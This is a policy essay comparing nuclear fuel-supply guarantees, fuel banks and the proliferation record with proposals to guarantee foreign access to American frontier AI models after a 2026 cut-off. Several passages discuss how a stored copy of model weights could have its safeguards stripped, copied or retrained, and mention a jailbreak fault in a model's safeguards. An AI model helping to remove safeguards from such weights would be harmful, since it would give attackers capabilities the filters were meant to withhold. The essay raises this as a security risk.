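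Existing agreements fall well short of guaranteeing access to AI. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety work, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to deploying AI in government, but do not cover the wider British market. The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade issues. Merchant therefore wants Australia's deal to stand alone.

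Under her proposal, Australia would promise nothing about its own AI development. It would offer processed gallium, a chipmaking metal of which China produces 98%, along with sites for training American models and national security tests of those models. She argues that an agreement lasts only as long as the interest behind it, so Australia needs to supply something the United States would miss. She says it does not yet have enough of this. A promise not to build frontier models would gain Australia little, because Washington does not expect such a programme to succeed and so gains nothing from stopping it. The UAE was in a similar position when it gave up enrichment, but it was dealing with a Congress that worried about weapons.

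Anton Leicht, who put the cost of a new frontier developer at about $500 billion, sets out in *Import Imperatives* how countries should buy AI instead. He separates three risks. Suppliers may raise prices or offer a weaker product, which a country can counter by keeping the freedom to switch. They may ration computing power, as oil exporters ration oil, which a country can counter by buying from data centres in many places. They may also cut a country off. Leicht thinks no country can avoid this last risk altogether, because building everything at home would ruin it in peacetime. He suggests secure domestic computing for national security, and a developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback for European allies.

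The most ambitious plan would make customer countries owners of the models they use. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that middle powers pool money, chips, data and researchers to build frontier models together. Members would get guaranteed access to the models, and their companies would build products on them. The founders would choose whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or release them openly.

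It is doubtful that the project could reach the frontier. By the plan's own figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 advanced chips in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. The European Union's planned sites would add chips, but not enough to match what Leicht thinks a competitor needs. The plan argues that clever methods can replace some of the spending, citing Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, though it describes their models as below the frontier. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, but that total includes people who now work for American companies and might not leave.

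| Proposal | What the recipient gets | What it gives | Its own frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency with chip agreement | Advanced chips, research and access | Certified national rules and monitoring | Allowed under supervision |
| US-led allied project | A part in joint frontier training | Support for the joint project | Probably absorbed into the project |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Infrastructure for permitted uses | Monitoring of chips and research | Banned for everyone above a computing limit |
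| Benefit sharing | Resources, access or money | In some versions, safety commitments | Allowed, though suppliers may hope for less of it |
| Australian access agreements | American models and local computing | Minerals, sites and security testing | No promise |
| Layered imports | Several suppliers and a fallback | Payment, and investment at home | No promise |
| Joint project of middle-sized powers | Guaranteed use of the joint models | Money, chips, data or staff | Continues, mainly through the project |

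### A health service without its model

Nuclear fuel guarantees and fuel banks can be tested as models for AI on an invented case. A health service has 10,000 clinicians who use a frontier model to summarise records and draft letters. The model saves each of them half an hour per working day, and an hour of their time costs $50. One Friday evening the American government orders the developer to stop serving foreigners, and the model comes back 18 days later, as Fable 5 did. The service goes without it for 12 full working days and loses 60,000 hours, worth $3 million. In June customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which would have reduced the loss, but this example assumes a wider order that covers those too.

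An ordinary contract would cover little of the loss. Dennis and colleagues put moderate use of a leading model at about $18 a month in early 2025, so the service would pay about $180,000 a month for all its clinicians. A refund for 18 days would be $108,000, less than 4% of the loss. The supplier might not owe even that, since contracts often excuse a company that stops service because the law requires it. A contract could in principle promise more, but the developer would then have to insure all its foreign customers at once against action by its own government.

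The export exemption that Merchant wants is stronger and resembles the British nuclear guarantee, though Britain also made the IAEA the judge of any refusal. An exemption alone would not have been enough in June, because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans in time and cut off everyone. The health service would also need its own accounts, which the developer could leave running. The exemption would have to cover clinicians of every nationality, as the American exemption of 26 June covered the foreign employees of trusted partners. If both conditions held, the service would keep full access.

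Substitute suppliers would work if the health service had prepared. Leicht recommends software that lets a customer switch models, and the service could keep a second model that it had already tested on its own records. It might then lose one working day, or 5,000 hours, in the switch. Without that preparation, staff would have to check whether the new model gets doses and diagnoses right, and access to the old model might return before they finished. Ukraine had the same problem with nuclear fuel assemblies.

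The substitute also needs spare computing power just when the first supplier's other customers are looking for it. AI companies would presumably want payment for keeping some free, as the enrichment companies did. An order against all American developers would remove most of the good substitutes at once. The service would then turn to a European developer or an open-weight model, which might well be good enough for letters.

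Under a reserve, a third party outside the United States would keep a copy of the weights and enough computing power to run them. The health service might again lose a day while it connected to the new machines. None of the proposals goes this far. The nearest practice is the transfer of closed models into classified government systems, which Merchant mentions as partial protection against a cut-off. The running cost would be modest for one health service, but the machines would be needed for only 18 days a year even if a cut-off happened every year. The third party could rent them out the rest of the time, on condition that customers give them up when an emergency starts.

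The legal terms are harder. An American cloud company could not be the custodian, because Washington can give it orders about its data centres abroad. The developer would also need advance permission to export the weights, without the kind of consent rights that the IAEA refused to accept on its uranium. Then somebody would have to decide when to open the reserve. The Angarsk reserve does not cover cut-offs for technical reasons. In June the American government was worried about a fault in the model's safeguards and could have called its order a technical recall. A custodian that went on serving everyone would be spreading what the government wanted to stop. It could perhaps serve the hospitals and block requests to write code, but the agreement would have to specify this beforehand.

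A share in a joint project would protect the service from an American order if the project ran its models on its members' own machines. A project that served its members centrally would be like Eurodif, where Iran's experience showed the danger of depending on the host. Abecassis and colleagues reply that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold access. Licensing the weights to every member would remove that dependence but make copies harder to protect.

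A service protected in this way also loses time if the joint model is worse than the American one. If the joint model saves each clinician 25 minutes a day instead of 30, for example, the service loses 833 hours every working day. After 72 working days, it has lost as many hours as it would in the whole cut-off. A share makes sense if the service expects long or frequent cut-offs, or if the joint model is nearly as good as the American one.

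| Device | Hours lost in the 18 days | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | 60,000 | Nothing; at best the service gets a refund |
| Contract with export exemption | None | The developer can keep exempt customers connected |
| Substitute, tested beforehand | About 5,000 | The second supplier has capacity and the order does not cover it |
| Substitute, untested | Up to 60,000 | Testing takes less than 18 days |
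| Reserve | About 5,000 | The custodian may open it and holds a recent copy |
| Share in a joint project | None beyond the daily 833 | The host keeps serving all members |

### Where the fuel devices stop fitting

Stored uranium does not deteriorate, but a stored model soon loses its value. Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset", and Leicht writes that countries cannot stockpile AI capability. The plan from Oxford puts the best open models about three months behind closed ones in some capabilities, and more than six months behind overall. If those gaps persist, a sealed copy of the best closed model would be little better than the open models available within a year, and for some tasks within about three months. New closed models also arrive quickly. During the 18 days of the June cut-off, another American developer released its newest models to selected partners.

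A reserve would therefore need a new copy every few months, and the supplier could quietly weaken it by not sending the next one. How much this matters depends on the user. A model that wrote good discharge letters in June will still write them in December, but a team defending hospital computers has a bigger problem, because attackers may have newer models. The treaty against superintelligence would make a reserve last longer by holding back the models that would make the stored one obsolete.

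A state would have to enrich reactor fuel much further to make a weapon, but a copy of a model's weights is ready to use. Whoever holds it can run it without the developer's filters, retrain it and copy it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so a reserve of Fable 5 kept for hospitals would contain most of what a hacker would want. The reserve would need better protection than AI companies had in 2024, when, according to Belfield, none could reliably keep out criminal groups or thieves on its own staff.

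Suppliers could reduce this risk by storing a weaker model or one trained only for medical work. They could also lock the weights inside tamper-resistant machines that let customers use the model but not copy it, much as a nuclear supplier can provide finished fuel assemblies instead of hexafluoride. Dennis and colleagues discuss controls built into chips but say that their feasibility needs much more research. Until such controls work, a government that fears the spread of a model has good reason to keep it out of a foreign reserve, and customers most need a guarantee for the models that the government guards most closely.

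When a model stays on the developer's machines, the developer receives every request and can read it, refuse it or answer it badly. Uranium suppliers cannot directly monitor how their fuel is used, so they rely on IAEA inspectors to check for misuse. AI developers can set conditions and enforce them without inspectors, which makes them more willing to sell to countries they do not fully trust. The customer, however, has to accept that patient records pass through a foreign company's computers and that the service may change without notice. Abecassis and colleagues list data theft, degraded service and the developer's built-in values among the dangers.

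An AI guarantee would therefore have to cover quality as well as delivery. A laboratory can check that uranium contains 4.95% uranium-235, but it is much harder for a customer to show that a model has become slower or more cautious, or that Americans are using a better one. A customer with guaranteed access to Fable 5 would still have received the stricter filter that Anthropic added after the cut-off. Merchant's demand for parity with American users is the right kind of term, but checking it would require an inspector with access to both versions. The fuel banks never had to create an inspector of this kind.

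### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Some critics think AI policy should not draw on nuclear precedents at all. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, makes three objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is in weapons. AI has no input like enriched uranium that a few suppliers can deny to others. AI's strategic value also rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The commentary describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel and argues that a cartel fails if buyers can do without its product. It recommends building instead on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel.

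Belfield had already replied to the second objection by pointing out that each of the dual-use goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. The critics answer that smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China, that Chinese companies may catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. The events of June 2026 partly support both sides. The American government cut off the newest closed models within hours, but by Anthropic's account a Chinese open-weight model could find the same software flaws. Suppliers firmly control the best models, but that control weakens within months as open models improve.

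The objection about gradual value is a more serious problem for a nuclear-style bargain. A promise not to enrich uranium is clear because a country either has a centrifuge plant or does not, but a promise not to build frontier AI needs a threshold, which would have to change as algorithms improve. Under the draft treaty, a country could not train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a country could build an equally good model within the limit 16 months later. For this reason, the draft treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what ideas researchers are working on than to count centrifuges.

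Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends comparing AI to nuclear technology after reviewing 43 works that do so. She agrees that the two technologies differ in important ways, but argues that many authors do not rely on similarity. They use the nuclear record to find concepts, to learn what failed and to show that ambitious agreements were once taken seriously. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is a reasonable defence of studying the precedents, but not of copying them. Hatz also discusses the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A club that hands out chips on its own terms invites the same suspicion.

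*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series that Hatz co-wrote, takes the nuclear bargain seriously but notes that it would be hard to apply to AI, because AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material and nobody can yet reliably verify the safety of advanced systems. It suggests "if-then commitments", under which development continues unless tests find a dangerous capability that the parties have named in advance.

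A supplier's government could likewise agree not to cut off a foreign customer's access unless an independent tester found one of the listed dangers. The tester would have the role that the IAEA has in Britain's nuclear guarantee. Anthropic would probably have welcomed such a test of the jailbreak in June, but the American government would have had to let an outsider overrule it on a question of national security, which it did not accept even for the uranium in its own fuel reserve.

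## Whether guaranteed access lowers demand for national programmes: the cases compared

The fuel promises made since the 1960s differ in who made them, what the customer gave up and who could release the fuel.

| Case | Guarantor | Promise | What the recipient gives up | Who decides on release | Used? | Did the recipient enrich? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Tarapur, 1963 | United States | All the station's enriched uranium for 30 years | Fuel from anyone else for that station | US government | Yes, until the early 1980s | Not on a large scale by 1993 |
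| Brazil, 1970s | United States | Enrichment for Angra 1, as an ordinary customer | Nothing | US government | Lost under the 1978 Act | Yes |
| Iran, Bushehr, 2005 | Russia | Fuel for ten years | The spent fuel | Russian government | Yes | Yes |
| Iran, six-power offer, 2006 | Six governments | A five-year reserve and a share in a Russian plant | Enrichment, at least during talks | Never settled | Refused | Yes |
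| Iran, free fuel, 2026 | United States | Free reactor fuel | Enrichment for ten years | US government | Refused | Yes; unclear since the 2025 bombing |
| Ukraine's share at Angarsk, 2010 | Russia | 60,000 SWU a year at market prices | Nothing | Russian government | Yes, from 2012 | No |
| Angarsk reserve, 2010 | Russia, through the IAEA | 120 tonnes of LEU hexafluoride | Nothing | IAEA Director General, then Russia for the export licence | No known delivery | No recipient yet |
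| IAEA bank, 2019 | IAEA | 90 tonnes of LEU hexafluoride | Nothing | IAEA Director General | No known delivery | No recipient yet |
| UAE, 2009 | United States, alongside commercial contracts | To "endeavor" to ensure supply | Enrichment and reprocessing at home | US government for American fuel | The contracts, yes | No |

No government in the table stopped building an enrichment plant because of a fuel guarantee. Ukraine and the UAE have no plant, but neither had been building one.

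The case for guarantees is an argument about incentives. A report from the US National Academies reasons that countries may feel surer of their fuel, and so have less reason to enrich, if they own part of a multinational plant or can count on a backup when their supply stops. This is sensible, but it rests on four premises about the country that receives the promise:

- it wants security of supply more than anything else a national plant could give it;
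- it believes the promise;
- the promise covers what it wants;
- accepting costs it no status and closes off no future option.

### What the governments wanted

Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, quotes a CIA report that Brazil, which could choose between suppliers in 1975, picked West Germany mainly because it was willing to provide an enrichment plant. The United States had already refused Brazil's request for enrichment technology. A better American promise of fuel might have delayed the German deal, but it would not have given Brazil that technology.

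Pakistan had even less use for a fuel guarantee, because its only power reactor in the mid-1970s was a Canadian heavy-water model that ran on natural uranium. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had started a weapons programme after Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India, and he was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In August 1976 the Ford administration offered Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft if it gave up reprocessing, but the offer failed. When France later dropped the sale, Pakistan relied on A. Q. Khan's centrifuges instead.

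Iran already had Russian fuel for Bushehr, and its enrichment plant at Natanz was far too small to replace that supply, so security of supply cannot have been its main reason for enriching. Guaranteed fuel could meet the UAE's needs, because its government wanted electricity and had no use for an enrichment plant of its own.

### Whether they believed the promise

A government that stops trusting its supplier usually looks for another one. India turned to France and later to China and Russia, and Ukraine turned to Westinghouse and Urenco. Nine of the 17 countries whose requests were pending when the United States closed its order book in 1974 never built an enrichment plant. Broken promises have therefore mostly led customers to spread their orders among suppliers, which is much cheaper than enriching uranium themselves.

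Iran was resisting foreign control of the fuel cycle before any supplier had let it down, although it blames its distrust on Eurodif and on the American fuel it lost after the revolution. From 1974 to 1978 the United States negotiated to sell reactors to the Shah's government. The Ford administration wanted any plant that extracted plutonium from American fuel to be multinational, with the supplier country helping to run it. According to Cleary, US Ambassador Richard Helms reported that the Iranians resented this as a device to impose international control. They also thought it ridiculous in the Middle East, where they saw little chance of working closely with their neighbours. In May 1976 the Americans offered to buy back the spent fuel and supply fresh fuel, or to allow a national plant if the United States chose not to buy. Iran refused. Its negotiators gave way only after President Carter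 insisted on a veto, and the revolution came before the two countries signed the agreement.

These talks concerned reprocessing, and the Shah may have wanted a weapons option himself. In 1974 he was quoted as saying that Iran would have a nuclear weapon "without any doubt". Even so, the talks suggest that later disappointments hardened a position Iran already held.

Henry Kissinger publicly supported multinational plants as secretary of state but privately called the idea a "fraud". He thought a host country could expel the foreign partner, and that the partner's government might not protest for fear of damaging its other interests. Host and customer therefore each had reason to doubt the other.

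### What the promise covered

The fuel banks cover political cut-offs of enriched uranium for civilian power reactors. They do not meet the needs of Brazil's navy, which wanted fuel for a submarine, or of South Korean companies that want to sell fuel along with their reactors.

It also doesn't account for a general shortage. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment as a hedge against supply shocks, because the United States will ban Russian enriched uranium from 2028. If that is their motive, they are the customers the guarantees were designed for. But the existing reserves are too small to cover a general shortage, and Russia controls one of them. A much larger reserve might change some of these countries' plans.

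### Status and future options

An American policy study from the Shah's time noted Iran's "strong desires to be treated in a non-discriminatory manner". Half a century later, after the revolution, Iranian negotiators took an offer of free fuel as an insult. When the UAE promised not to enrich uranium, no neighbour had been offered better terms, so the promise did little harm to its prestige. Saudi Arabia was asked to make the same promise after Iran had won the right to a small enrichment programme, and it refused.

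Enrichment is also useful in bargaining. *Proliferation Persuasion*, a study from George Washington University, argues that countries able to make weapons material often wait for long periods without building a bomb because they use the technology to win concessions from allies and adversaries. Iran's behaviour is consistent with this. It has repeatedly offered to dilute, ship out or cap its uranium in exchange for something else. A government that thinks this way will compare a fuel guarantee with the concessions it could still win by keeping its enrichment plant, and reactor fuel is too cheap for the guarantee to be worth more.

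South Korea did stop in 1975, but for a different reason. President Park Chung-hee had decided on a secret weapons programme in 1974 and was negotiating to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to end help for South Korea's civilian nuclear programme and, more importantly, to withdraw American troops from the peninsula. Park dropped the purchase. Cleary attributes this to the whole economic and military relationship between the two countries, and notes that the Americans stepped in before there was a plant to give up. The threat worked because the United States could withdraw its support, whereas a fuel guarantee is meant to assure the customer that nobody will cut off its fuel.

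### What the statistical studies measured

The main statistical studies test whether civilian nuclear trade makes a country more likely to seek weapons, and their results conflict. They do not measure fuel guarantees.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of assistance that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying reactors. He supported the statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

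Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted power reactors instead of agreements. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements about nuclear power without starting to build a reactor. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons a year later. The delay was meant to reduce the chance of counting reactors that a government had built because it already wanted a bomb. The table gives his results, with the approximate number of weapons programmes that his percentages imply.

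| Country's situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

The answer depends on whether unfinished reactors count. If they do, countries with nuclear energy were two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year. But rich, industrialised countries are more likely to build reactors and to be able to build bombs. Once Miller controlled for industrial capacity and income, the odds for countries with nuclear energy were only 1.4 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. In seven of the nine versions of his model,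 nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

The data include only about 15 weapons programmes, so none of these results is firm. Removing one of the four programmes in the bottom row would cut the rate there from 0.51% to 0.38%. Miller admits that rare events limit the power of his tests, and he considers Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, a doubtful case. The study is good evidence against a large effect but provides little evidence about a small one.

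Miller gives two reasons why reactors might discourage countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and they make sanctions more expensive, because most countries with reactors import their fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

The second reason is a problem for supporters of guarantees, because if dependence on foreign fuel restrains a government, a fully reliable supply would remove some of that restraint. The fuel banks mostly avoid this by refusing to supply countries that break their inspection agreements, but a country that enriches legally under inspection could still draw on the IAEA's bank.

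Gibbons's *Supply to Deny* (2019) studies a different outcome, whether governments joined non-proliferation agreements. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on such agreements. Gibbons concludes from case studies that offering nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade governments to join, especially to join the NPT. She argues that studies like Fuhrmann's count the programmes that assistance may have encouraged but overlook the commitments it secured. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a review of her later book, the United States helped bring Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the NPT but failed to get Egypt to adopt the Additional Protocol.

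Her finding and Miller's both support attaching conditions to nuclear supply. They do not show that supply stops enrichment, because the NPT permits enrichment and Iran is a member. Herzog, in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020), cites a count of 31 countries that had at least an experimental enrichment or reprocessing plant between 1939 and 2012. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons and kept control of them, so most of the 31 did not go on to build them. Herzog's preliminary index suggests that the risk of proliferation is highest at a middle level of fuel-cycle development, because less advanced countries cannot build a bomb and much more advanced ones have already passed up many chances to. If he is right, a supplier's offer matters most while a country is still deciding what to build, as South Korea was in 1975.

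### Countries that never wanted a plant

The UAE's acceptance of a ban raises a problem for any such comparison, because the countries that accept a guarantee may be those that never planned to enrich. Suppose that 30 countries plan to build reactors. Two want an enrichment plant for prestige or military reasons, and the other 28 intend to buy their fuel. Suppliers offer all 30 a guarantee if they promise not to enrich. The 28 accept and keep their promise, while the other two refuse and build plants. A comparison would find enrichment in both countries without a guarantee and in none of the 28 with one, even though the offer changed nobody's plans. The comparison would look the same if one of the 28 had been about to build a plant and the guarantee had stopped it.

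A fairer test would look only at the few governments that had already spent money on enrichment or reprocessing, or were negotiating to buy a plant, when somebody offered them an alternative. Brazil, Iran and Pakistan went ahead, and South Korea stopped because of its alliance. This sample is biased in the opposite direction, because it includes only the governments that wanted the technology most. The effect of guarantees on undecided countries lies somewhere between the effects seen in the two groups, and nobody has found a good example of an undecided country.

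The statistical studies face a similar difficulty. A government that is considering a bomb has a reason to sign cooperation agreements, which would make assistance look more dangerous than it is. Countries with reactors may also be in safer regions or have nuclear-armed allies, which would make reactors look safer than they are. Miller tried to control for this, but no control can fully account for a government's secret intentions.

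### Galileo beside GPS

Satellite navigation is a useful check from outside the nuclear field because the supplier's offer was very generous. The United States gives everyone the civilian GPS signal for free and asks for no promise in return. The offer's weakness was American control of the signal, which the military deliberately made less accurate for civilians until 2000.

In 2007 Washington strengthened its promise by announcing that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to deliberately reduce the accuracy of the civilian signal. The United States thus gave up one means of interference in advance, which no government has done with reactor fuel. The European Union still continued with Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, which began its first services in December 2016.

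The EU had reasons beyond security of supply to build its own system. Galileo gave European governments an encrypted signal under their own control and gave European companies work building satellites, neither of which GPS could provide. By 2007 the EU had also spent years on the project, so political momentum may have mattered as much as distrust.

Galileo did not replace GPS. Ordinary phones use both systems, and each serves as a backup to the other. Most countries built nothing and use whichever signals are available. They resemble the reactor owners who spread their orders, except that they pay nothing for the backup. Galileo therefore suggests that even an excellent guarantee will not stop a group of countries from building its own system if it can afford one and wants more than the service, but that a good free service is enough for nearly everyone else.

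### National AI programmes

A health ministry or manufacturer that uses AI wants a product that works every day, much as a power company wants fuel. Guaranteed access could meet the demand for better public services and higher productivity if the guarantee also covered the model's quality.

Other reasons for a national programme would survive a perfect guarantee:

- **Defence.** Armed forces do not want a foreign company to read their requests or set limits on how they use a model.
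- **Language and values.** A guarantee gives a country the foreign developer's choices about what a model refuses and how it treats disputed history. Better coverage of a language is something a supplier could promise. Control over those choices is harder to sell.
- **Industry.** Access helps companies that build products on a model, but it does nothing for a company that wants to develop one.
- **Bargaining power.** A government with its own developers, chip factories or data centres has something to trade. One that only buys has its custom and whatever else the supplier happens to need.

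The projects governments have already funded give some idea of how much demand a guarantee could affect. Most of those in the CNAS index provide infrastructure such as data centres. Guaranteed access might increase this spending, because a country that relies on foreign models will want to run them on its own soil. It is more likely to reduce spending on the models that governments are training from scratch. Those models are all below the frontier, so their sponsors cannot have expected them to match the best American ones. The sponsors presumably wanted a fallback in case they lost access to foreign models, better support for a local language, or a domestic industry. A guarantee would remove only the need for a fallback.

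A guarantee of access to AI is harder to believe than a guarantee of fuel was. The UAE could spread its enrichment orders over companies that answer to different governments. The best AI models come mostly from a few American companies under one government, which showed in June 2026 how quickly it can cut off foreign customers. Customers also cannot stockpile AI as they can fuel.

Most countries would give up nothing by accepting limits, because they could not afford a frontier developer anyway, so suppliers would gain little from the promise. The few that might build something competitive, such as the European Union acting together, would be giving up a real option. If they changed their minds four years later, they could reproduce the models from the year they stopped with about one sixty-fourth of the computing power, if the amount needed keeps halving at the present rate. But they would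 have lost the staff and experience needed to catch up with the newest models. Uranium enrichment is different, because a plant started four years late would still produce the same uranium as everyone else's.

The form of access also matters. If Fuhrmann is right that technical help tempts governments to go further, a promise of chips and training is more likely to encourage national programmes than a promise of access to a model that runs on the developer's machines. Governments that want a domestic AI industry will prefer the chips for that reason.

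So a guarantee would probably have the most effect on governments that want AI mainly for services and are undecided about building a fallback. It could save them from building a mediocre national model. It would have much less effect on the countries with the largest budgets, which have several of the other motives.

### Open-weight models instead of a guarantee

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model does not have to rely on anyone's promise of access, because no one can take the copy back. It gives up nothing in return, and it can run the model on secret data and cheaply retrain it for its own language. For routine public services, open-weight models are already a workable alternative to guaranteed access, and they cost less than training a model from scratch.

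Open models cover less than a guarantee would because they are still weaker at demanding work such as cyber defence. Users also need enough chips to run them, and governments can restrict chip exports. Many of the most popular open models are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing new ones. If they did, a country would keep the models it had downloaded but fall further behind each month, like the holder of a sealed reserve.

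Open models weaken the case for training a general-purpose model at public expense, because a government can start from one that somebody else has paid for. They also let countries that could never have trained a model afford a modest national programme. This will probably lead to more national programmes, most of them small and built on foreign models. Whether this should concern suppliers depends on what they wanted to prevent. Adapting a model for hospital letters is harmless, but anyone who downloads the model, including a government, can also remove its safeguards.
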